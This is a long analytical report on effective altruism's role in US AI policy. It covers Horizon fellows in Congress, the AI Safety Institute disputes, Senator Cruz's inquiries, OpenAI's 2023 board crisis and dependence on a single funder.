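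The word "infiltration" overstates how far politicians were persuaded. Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction." Senator Cory Booker, also a Democrat, was more worried about AI already in use, for example to select résumés. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard that the newcomers were struggling to win people over because they seemed arrogant and asked for "huge things" where Washington expected modest, concrete requests. If Hanson was right, the scale of their proposals was limiting their influence before many officials knew about their donors.

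A later Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a loose campaign by richer opponents: IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said advanced AI "freaked" him out, was now unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on it. He had already been noncommittal in Bordelon's December article, where he asked why tech-funded groups weren't pressing him about present harms such as bias in facial recognition.

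### Disputes over the AI Safety Institute

Biden's order led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST about research grants it was planning for the new institute. Agency staff had told the committee in November that they intended to fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition. The lawmakers also complained that AI safety researchers often hid behind secrecy and failed to provide evidence for their claims.

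The lawmakers did not name the two groups, but two anonymous sources told Politico that one was RAND and that the committee was worried about its ties to Open Philanthropy, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. The letter's footnotes did cite a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. NIST responded that it was exploring a competitive process and had not made any decisions. The letter pressed NIST to open the grants to competition, but there is no public evidence that RAND lost a grant because of it, or that EA ties concerned the lawmakers more than the lack of competition did.

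The complaint did not turn Congress against the institute. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) reports that Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Senator Maria Cantwell asked for $10 million to set it up in January 2024. Three of the six lawmakers who had written to NIST made a similar request in February, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Their request makes it harder to attribute support for the funding to the influence of Horizon fellows, whom Young, Heinrich and Rounds had hosted. In March, Schumer announced that NIST would receive up to $10 million.

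That same day, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* started a second dispute. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, was in line for a senior post at NIST. Two anonymous sources said NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign because they feared his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said he had been rushed through the hiring process.

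VentureBeat said its sources had direct knowledge of the situation but did not say they worked at NIST, and it named nobody who had threatened to leave. The one expert it quoted by name, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, sympathized with NIST scientists who were wary of testing for hypothetical risks. He also called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order required.

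Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety on April 16, according to NIST. By then, an Ars Technica report was calling the supposed revolt a "rumor," but Slashdot excerpted the report under the headline *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. Christiano got some bad publicity from the dispute but still got the job.

### Senator Cruz's inquiry

Other outlets retold Bordelon's findings in harsher language. Four days after the first article, Fortune published *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), which said Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. In March 2024, the New York Post ran a story about effective altruists "secretly" placing followers in Biden's White House.

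In July 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited both Politico and the Post in letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. According to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, the White House had announced in April that agencies had finished their early tasks under Biden's AI order, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that staff paid by outside groups had done much of the work. In the letter to Commerce, he demanded a list of everyone working there under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and similar programs, along with their duties and contracts. He also named Christiano as an official with close ties to a dominant AI company.

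Cruz's complaint about disclosure was fair, since no central list of these assignments existed. His conclusion that large AI companies were steering policy "from the inside" went further than his evidence. He counted Moskovitz's fellows as Big Tech's, but their funding came from Moskovitz, a philanthropist who had co-founded Facebook and invested in Anthropic, and not from either company.

In a September letter, Cruz demanded that RAND explain its role in the order and identify everyone who had worked on it. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI. He also wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, but VentureBeat had reported in January that Matheny left it at the end of 2023. Cruz tied the order to what he called the administration's censorship of social media and described NIST's safety standards as "woke." Raji and Foushee had complained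 that effective altruists were drawing attention away from bias and disinformation, while Cruz accused RAND of helping a Democratic administration police both.

Late in 2024, Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) reports that the group had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco and lobbied federal officials on AI.

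The letters generated press coverage, and the recipients had to spend time and get legal advice, but the letters do not seem to have led to any published findings or penalties. As a member of the minority, Cruz could not issue subpoenas on his own. He gained more power in 2025, when Republicans took the Senate and he became chairman, but his later inquiry into an AI nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, concerned its use of federal grants and was unrelated to effective altruism.

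### The stories return in 2025

The old reports gained a new use after Republicans took control of the White House. In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* presented Matheny as a "doomsayer" who might obstruct Trump's AI agenda. An anonymous former Defense Department official said Matheny had deliberately placed people who shared his "AI-doomerism" in government and at its contractors.

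The main document Fox cited was a speech Matheny gave to an effective altruism conference in 2017, when he worked for the intelligence agencies' research arm. He urged the audience to take government jobs, saying that even fairly junior positions could "wield incredible influence," and also recommended work at think tanks and contractors. The speech shows that effective altruists had a plan to gain influence by entering government. But Matheny described the plan to a conference audience, and many movements encourage their members to go into public service. The claim that he later picked staff for their beliefs rests on the unnamed official. RAND replied that he valued a wide range of views and had no role in crafting Biden's order, though its researchers had supplied analysis when policymakers asked. It added that much of its current work supported Trump's AI Action Plan.

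Later that year, the conservative Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported nine Horizon fellows in the offices of congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had also taken fellows. These numbers weaken the claim that Horizon is a Democratic operation and show that plenty of Republicans were willing to host a fellow. The Examiner gave no dates, however, so the count cannot show whether Republican offices became warier after 2023.

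The Examiner came closer than Bordelon had to linking a fellow with a bill. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China, but so do national security hawks, and Banks already saw China as a threat. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Horizon said it took no policy positions and that hosts decided what fellows worked on. A source close to the institute said some fellows were skeptical of effective altruism and of export controls.

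Bordelon and the Examiner established who paid, where the fellows worked and what many people in the network believed, which is enough to justify asking for disclosure. Neither published an instruction from Open Philanthropy to a fellow, or a congressional office's account of a fellow pushing a funder's agenda against the member's wishes. The suggestion that the donors were directing legislation rests on the fellows' closeness to the bills.

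Horizon kept growing after the publicity. By its 2026 call for applicants, it had more than 100 current and former fellows, and over 90% of its alumni had taken full-time jobs in policy and government. It was offering fellows $130,000 a year and had added a senior level that paid at least $190,000.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) used government records to trace another hire. While in the White House, Matheny had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, a CSET colleague who later helped design limits on chip exports to China. Georgetown University paid Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and pointed out that Trump had hired AI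 experts under the same law.

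## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The firing put effective altruism in headlines around the world. At least two of the four directors who voted for it had EA ties, and within days investors and columnists were calling it a coup by people who feared an AI apocalypse. Altman was back in five days. Later evidence, much of it given under oath, suggests the main cause was a dispute over his honesty.

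### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the business that had grown out of it. The directors' job was to protect the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, even at investors' expense. Four of the six directors removed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of CSET, the Georgetown technology policy center. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president.

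In its announcement of the firing, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. He quit the same day. Three other employees left, including the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

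By Monday the directors had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former executive at the streaming site Twitch. All four called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission" in a memo quoted in the discussion thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. Good Morning America reported that Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, announced it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department. More than 700 employees, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, according to Broadband Breakfast's *One Year After ChatGPT, Washington Still Working Out its Relationship to AI* (2023). Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

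Early on Wednesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

### The directors' EA ties

Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures, the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent charity. The wiki page *Tasha McCauley* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that McCauley's husband, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, is a longtime effective altruist. Alexander added that D'Angelo had never explicitly identified with effective altruism or the AI risk movement.

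Reporters differed on how many directors had EA ties. Fortune (2023) said "at least two", meaning Toner and McCauley. The news site Semafor counted three, and VentureBeat later wrote that every director who did not work for OpenAI had EA connections, which would include D'Angelo. Even if D'Angelo counts, these directors held only three of the six board seats, so they needed Sutskever's vote for a majority.

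### The coup story

OpenAI's leaders were nervous about effective altruism before the firing. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed the problem on Slack two days earlier, and that one of them worried the press would portray the company as "a bunch of effective altruists." A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried two weeks before the Slack discussion. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a second-hand summary, adds that the investor Peter Thiel had repeatedly warned Altman that effective altruists had "taken over" OpenAI.

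The board's vague announcement left its motives unclear, and Altman's side quickly offered an explanation. McCauley later testified that directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup," The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications manager advising Altman, blamed the firing on rogue effective altruists and wanted Altman's side to fight back hard on social media, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. This account, like McCauley's, is second-hand, so it is weak evidence that Altman's advisers planned the story.

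Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, blamed the removal on a coup by effective altruists and "decels," slang for people who want to slow AI down. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have held back free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked the Georgetown job title of Helen Toner, one of the directors, as the kind that gives a false sense of understanding business. Khosla was OpenAI's first venture investor and stood to lose money if the company fell apart.

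Several news outlets gave much the same explanation. The Daily Beast ran *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*. *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, in the Wall Street Journal (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023), presented the firing as a sign of effective altruism's influence and Altman's return as a sign of its limits. *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, in the British magazine Spiked (Orlowski, 2023), claimed that the board "consists of EA enthusiasts," which went well beyond the known ties. DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) said only that the directors' ideals "may" have influenced them.

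The directors did little to correct any of this at the time. Toner did not speak at length in public until May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The coup story had been circulating for six months by then.

### What the directors had against Altman

In that interview, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and sometimes lying to it. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Neither complaint depends on any view about whether AI will cause human extinction.

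OpenAI's new board commissioned an outside review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the previous directors and Altman, not from worries about safety, security, the speed of development, the company's finances or what it told investors and customers. It also found that their announcement of the firing had accurately described their reasons. The firm criticized the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had the authority to fire him but that his conduct did not require it.

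OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not release the full report. A company selling AI has an interest in saying that nobody was worried about safety. But the new board had no obvious reason to clear its predecessors of acting out of ideology, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable," according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

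The most detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, who accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. At the start of the memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the request for the memo had most likely come from D'Angelo. He wanted Altman fired, and had been considering his removal for at least a year while he waited for a board on which Altman's friends were not a majority.

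Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he did not check her claims with the other people involved because, he said, it had not occurred to him. By 2025 he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." Murati gave some of that firsthand evidence in testimony played at the trial in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board.

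Murati's example makes it harder to separate honesty from safety, because it concerns whether directors could trust what the chief executive told them about safety reviews. But directors would not need to be effective altruists to object, because the safe development of AI was part of the mission they were supposed to protect.

*Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner told the jury there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman rejected this description. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Those claims were about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

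### The evidence that ideology mattered

The coup story had some basis. During the crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Staff quoted the remark in their letter to criticize the board. Her position follows from the nonprofit's charter, which treated the business only as a means to an end, but it alarmed people whose jobs and shares were at stake. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that this was not one of them.

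Sutskever also described a call that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He recalled that the other directors were much more open to the idea than he was, Toner most of all. Practical obstacles soon ended the talks. After the transcript came out, Toner wrote that she had not arranged the call and that he was wrong to say the other directors had supported a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Sutskever had said he did not know which company approached the other first. If he is right about the rest, some directors were willing to put OpenAI under the leaders of a rival with EA ties, but only after they had fired Altman and the company was in danger of collapse.

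Toner had also annoyed Altman in October by co-writing a paper that compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. Altman reprimanded her and tried to get her off the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*, which cited the New York Times. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper and, at one point, supported removing her. That would be odd if the two had been plotting together on behalf of effective altruism.

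The charge that the directors were too inexperienced for their role has better support. Semafor argued at the time that effective altruists were "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms," and the journalist Garrison Lovely set out to test that claim in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* (2023). Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced, and WilmerHale found that the directors had not foreseen how much their decision would destabilize the company. Inexperience is a fair criticism of these directors, but D'Angelo and Sutskever also misjudged the reaction.

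OpenAI's lawyers still found the EA ties useful two years later. In the deposition, one of them asked Sutskever about Toner's time at Open Philanthropy and then about Holden Karnofsky, its former head, who had joined OpenAI's board as part of the 2017 grant. She then had Sutskever confirm that Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The questions suggested that Toner had been helping a competitor, but Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy and offered no evidence that it had influenced her vote.

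### Reactions in Washington

In the Politico article *Altman's OpenAI ouster leaves D.C. asking*, Zach Graves, the head of the Foundation for American Innovation, predicted "more scrutiny" of effective altruists, probably from both parties, because they had broken into the mainstream. Of the senators leading work on AI, only Mike Rounds commented. The offices of Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal did not respond to Politico, and those of Todd Young and Josh Hawley declined to comment. Heinrich, Blumenthal, Young and Rounds had all hosted Horizon fellows, so some of them may have wanted to avoid questions about effective altruism, but they may also have been waiting to see who would run OpenAI.

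Outside Congress, opponents of AI regulation drew broader conclusions. *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI*, an essay in a policy newsletter, connected the directors to Bankman-Fried and accused effective altruists of "grandiosity, catastrophism, government rent seeking, and poor judgment." Rent seeking means using government rules for private gain. Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, told Broadband Breakfast only that there was "a little bit of a policy angle" in the background.

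By January 2024, VentureBeat was citing the firing as a reason to pay attention to effective altruism's influence on AI security policy. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, told the site that he did not think language models posed an existential threat and criticized how the movement quantified good deeds. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, wanted safeguards on AI but no association with the movement. He said officials had been working on AI risks long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles." Neither man mentioned Altman's firing in the published interviews, so their comments don't show that it caused their distaste for effective altruism.

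Others in Washington took the crisis as an argument for regulation. Axios' *AI may have lost its poster boy in DC* (2023) predicted that the turmoil would convince more lawmakers that AI needed rules whoever ran the companies, and would remind them not to rely so heavily on Altman to explain the technology. In August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. They treated Toner and her fellow former directors as credible witnesses rather than zealots, and quoted their complaints about Altman's candor as reasons to distrust him.

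The clearest losses were at OpenAI, where the two directors with the best-documented EA ties lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that she had worried that their replacements after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience." In March 2024 the company added three more directors, with backgrounds in philanthropy, entertainment and grocery delivery. In Washington, Paul Christiano joined the AI Safety Institute that spring despite the predicted scrutiny. He later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls the company, while continuing to advise the institute's successor under Trump.

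## Dependence on one large funder and the closure of the Center for AI Policy

Most of the EA ties that opponents have found in Washington lead to one grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, and through it to the donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. OpenAI's lawyers asked about Helen Toner's time at Open Philanthropy, Politico investigated its grants to RAND and Horizon, and Senator Cruz mistook it for an arm of the AI companies. Because AI safety groups rely on this one couple, an attack on them affects everyone they fund, and Republicans can hold Moskovitz's politics against grantees who don't share them. Projects that the couple are too cautious to support may never get started.

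### How much of the money comes from one source

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant seekers, estimates how much the main funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and how much they expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
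| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Others | about $30 million | about $50 million |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70% of the money in 2025. The estimates are rough because some money appears twice when funders give to one another, and the $400 million leaves out any grants that Coefficient Giving did not publish. But using the $351 million that Coefficient Giving itself reported barely changes the share.

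Nobody seems to have published a comparable share for policy work alone. Open Philanthropy told applicants for AI governance grants that each of the other donors it advised gave "far less to this issue each year" than it did. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it and Good Ventures provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and asked new donors to correct its blind spots. It added that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source.

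The Horizon Institute would find it hard to reduce its dependence on Good Ventures, which gave it $11.8 million in 2023. To keep a grant of that size while bringing Good Ventures down to half of its income, Horizon would have to raise another $11.8 million a year elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, made 89 grants in 2025, averaging about $390,000. Horizon would need about 30 grants of that size to raise the full amount. It could also turn down money from Good Ventures and shrink.

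Opponents need little research to use this dependence against a grantee. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an article in The Dossier, a hostile newsletter, attacked the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters at NBC News, Bloomberg, The Guardian and other outlets. It traced Tarbell's money to Open Philanthropy and then to "a left-wing tech billionaire." The same attack would work against most groups in the field, whatever they publish, though readers do have good reason to ask who pays for reporting on AI.

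### Moskovitz's politics and Good Ventures' limits

Moskovitz is a major Democratic donor. He spent up to $100 million to defeat Donald Trump in the 2020 election cycle, according to Schleifer's *DustinBucks* (2024). *The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report from the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, puts his political donations at $135 million, with nothing for Republicans. These gifts are separate from Good Ventures' grants, since a foundation may not contribute to campaigns. A Republican office can therefore see a strictly nonpartisan grantee as a Democratic donor's project.

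Good Ventures also became more selective. In June 2024 it announced in *An update from Good Ventures* that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It also no longer planned to expand into new causes by default, though it still planned to spend more in its existing areas. The causes it dropped included the welfare of wild animals and farmed invertebrates, and research on whether AI systems could have moral standing. These fields are so small that even this share of Good Ventures' budget could be most of the funding they receive.

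Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, blames the shift on Moskovitz's concern for his reputation. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, introduced by TimothyTelleenLawton (2025), Habryka dated the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024 and argued that it had stifled Open Philanthropy. Lightcone was among the groups that lost Good Ventures' support, so he had a grievance, but he also knew the funders well. Moskovitz objected to calling the problem public relations. He said unusual grants also took energy to explain and defend, burdened the wider movement, and would be easier to sustain if more donors shared the responsibility. The period Habryka named includes Bankman-Fried's trial and Politico's series on Open Philanthropy. That bad publicity could have made Moskovitz more cautious, but neither man's account establishes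 that it did.

The limits mattered most in Washington when they affected conservatives. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would avoid policy work that was even slightly right of center, and that this discouraged people from starting groups that could work with Republicans. One person close to the funders called the claim false without elaborating. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team acknowledged that Good Ventures had said it was the wrong funder for "some kinds" of right-of-center AI advocacy. But the team member said the boundaries were fuzzy and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors. By this account, millions of dollars were available, but there were too few promising projects.

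Both sides had some evidence. Open Philanthropy had previously funded the American Conservative Union's work on criminal justice, and Good Ventures paid for Horizon fellows who went to Republican offices. Those grants contradict the broadest version of Habryka's claim, but they did not fund conservative advocacy on AI, the subject of the dispute. Habryka also estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so a referral to another funder was a poor substitute for a Good Ventures grant. The staff member said this was not true of AI governance, and Habryka conceded that he knew less about that area. The shortage of projects may be partly due to people not bothering to design a conservative AI group if they expect the largest donor to turn it down.

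By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work, case by case. That month Coefficient Giving wrote that some conservative groups that might do "influential and helpful work on AI policy" may still not suit Good Ventures. It also argued that right-of-center groups benefit from having recognizably right-of-center donors. If so, a large donation from Moskovitz could hurt a conservative group more than a refusal would, and only a different donor could solve the problem.

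### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy was a small 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for binding rules on the most advanced AI. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. In 2025, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, publicly appealed for money and warned that the center would otherwise have to close within 30 days.

The center's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, first published in April 2024. It proposed licensing the most capable general-purpose models. Developers would have to pass outside safety evaluations, and a new government office could block a release if it found the evaluation inadequate. The office could hire technical staff outside the usual rules and pay them closer to market rates. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialized AI chips in a quarter would have to report the sales, and the largest data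 centers would have to verify their customers' identities. If an AI disaster caused at least $1 billion in tangible damage, the victims could sue, and a developer could not escape liability by blaming a smaller business partner. In April 2025 the center rewrote the bill to appeal more to Republicans, making it rely more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy.

Few in Congress had proposed anything so broad. Green-Lowe noted that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had published a one-page framework in 2023 but had not turned it into a bill. Mitt Romney and three other senators wrote a bill in December 2024, but it dealt only with the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The center was thus asking for the kind of "huge things" that the economist Robin Hanson had thought Washington would resist no matter who asked.

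The center had no trouble getting meetings. In just under two years, its staff, who averaged about six, held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Green-Lowe acknowledged that even unwelcome groups can usually see a junior aide once or twice, but he said that legislative directors and committee lawyers met with the center repeatedly and asked for its advice. Several offices invited it to suggest AI safety measures for the 2026 defense and spending bills, and it submitted 15.

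The center's influence on legislation is harder to assess. According to Green-Lowe, three offices accepted edits that would have strengthened their bills, for instance by protecting the financial independence of safety officials. None of the bills passed, and he would not name the offices because that would breach their confidence. The center was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million bill to help synthetic DNA sellers check who their customers are. Green-Lowe thought it absurd that no other group had endorsed such an uncontroversial bill.

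### Why the center could not raise money

The center ran out of money and closed in mid-2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it earlier, but the large funders it approached either refused or gave too little to keep it open. Open Philanthropy praised its policy ideas but doubted its political skill and lobbying record. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, said it had found more promising opportunities than its donors could pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller EA grantmaker, sent a form letter. One of its managers later told Green-Lowe that he feared the center was blurring the line between unreliable AI and AI that could wipe out humanity to gain political influence. Green-Lowe denied this and pointed to articles in which the center had openly warned of extinction.

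The center was partly to blame for its closure. A former employee who discussed the closure with people familiar with the funders came to think the center's mistakes had mattered more than he first believed. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. A funder could have rejected it for these reasons alone.

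Green-Lowe put more weight on how the funders made decisions. He estimated that the field employed three AI governance researchers for every advocate, and that grantmakers with research backgrounds outnumbered those with advocacy experience by four to one. He complained that no grantmaker had told him how many meetings, edited bills or press mentions would justify a grant. This is a rejected applicant's view, but Open Philanthropy's explanation partly supports it. The funder said it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups because such grants were more sensitive and had worse tax treatment, which made money for these groups scarce.

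Funders had reason to be cautious about lobbying because clumsy lobbying can turn a party against an issue or lock in a poor law, whereas a bad research paper mostly wastes money. Some also worried that a weak group would use up the limited time staffers had for AI. The former employee doubted this, because a staffer who becomes interested in AI may take more meetings on it. Representative Bill Foster, for example, came to a demonstration the center organized and later attended other AI safety events.

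None of these explanations involves congressional offices shunning the center because of effective altruism. Green-Lowe claimed that the center had helped shift press coverage away from "an unhealthy interest in our movement's funding sources" and toward its proposals. If he was right, the shift didn't last, since Fox News and David Sacks were attacking the donors again by that fall. EA ties may have contributed indirectly, if Open Philanthropy considered lobbying grants sensitive partly because reporters and lawmakers had made an issue of its money, but this is plausible rather than documented. The better-supported conclusion is that the center depended on a handful of grantmakers with similar backgrounds and had few other funders to turn to when they were unconvinced.

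### What the hostile totals count

Critics rarely describe the field as short of money. Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate of more than $1 billion. *Test Information Space*, a page of bookmarks, preserves her explanation of the figure. Two summaries of public data gave totals of $500 million and $883 million. Neither included $665 million given to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Adding it raised the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

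The institute's $665 million was a single gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin in 2021, according to EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*. It accounts for 43% to 57% of the total, depending on which summary is used. Weiss-Blatt's figure combines grants that many groups received over several years with one donation that a single institute could spend over time. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of the money committed to the cause but a poor guide to annual spending.

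The billion dollars covers more than lobbying. Roytburg notes that Weiss-Blatt's map of the field includes university labs and blogs as well as advocacy groups. The Center for AI Policy's former employee estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to advocacy. He wanted more money for advocacy, which gave him a reason to define it narrowly, but even several times that share would leave most of the billion for other work. Sacks nevertheless called the funding "propaganda money" and used it to explain why only 39% of Americans in one poll thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 83% of people in China. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about.

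The Bull Moose Project gives a much larger but less informative total, saying that effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic have deployed $5.9 billion. Of this, $3.9 billion is the total of all Coefficient Giving's grants, including those for malaria nets and farm animals. Another $611 million is political giving by donors including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. The report's summary does not break down the remaining $1.4 billion.

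Published figures for Open Philanthropy's spending on AI through 2025 add up to roughly $850 million, or 22% of the $3.9 billion and 14% of the $5.9 billion. The figures for 2024 and 2025 may leave out some policy grants, but including them would not make AI the majority of Coefficient Giving's spending.

The $5.9 billion total became more misleading as people repeated it. The group's president, Buzzetti, wrote in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* that "AI safety" groups had spent the money "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes," although the total also covered spending on things like bed nets. The New York Post described it as spending by doomers, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) was more careful and listed nonprofit grants among the uses of the money,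 but it cited the total right after saying that the movement had spent billions on the debate over AI. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* made a similar point with a different number, saying that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave $1.25 billion in 2025, but Coefficient Giving alone gave about $1 billion that year across all its causes.

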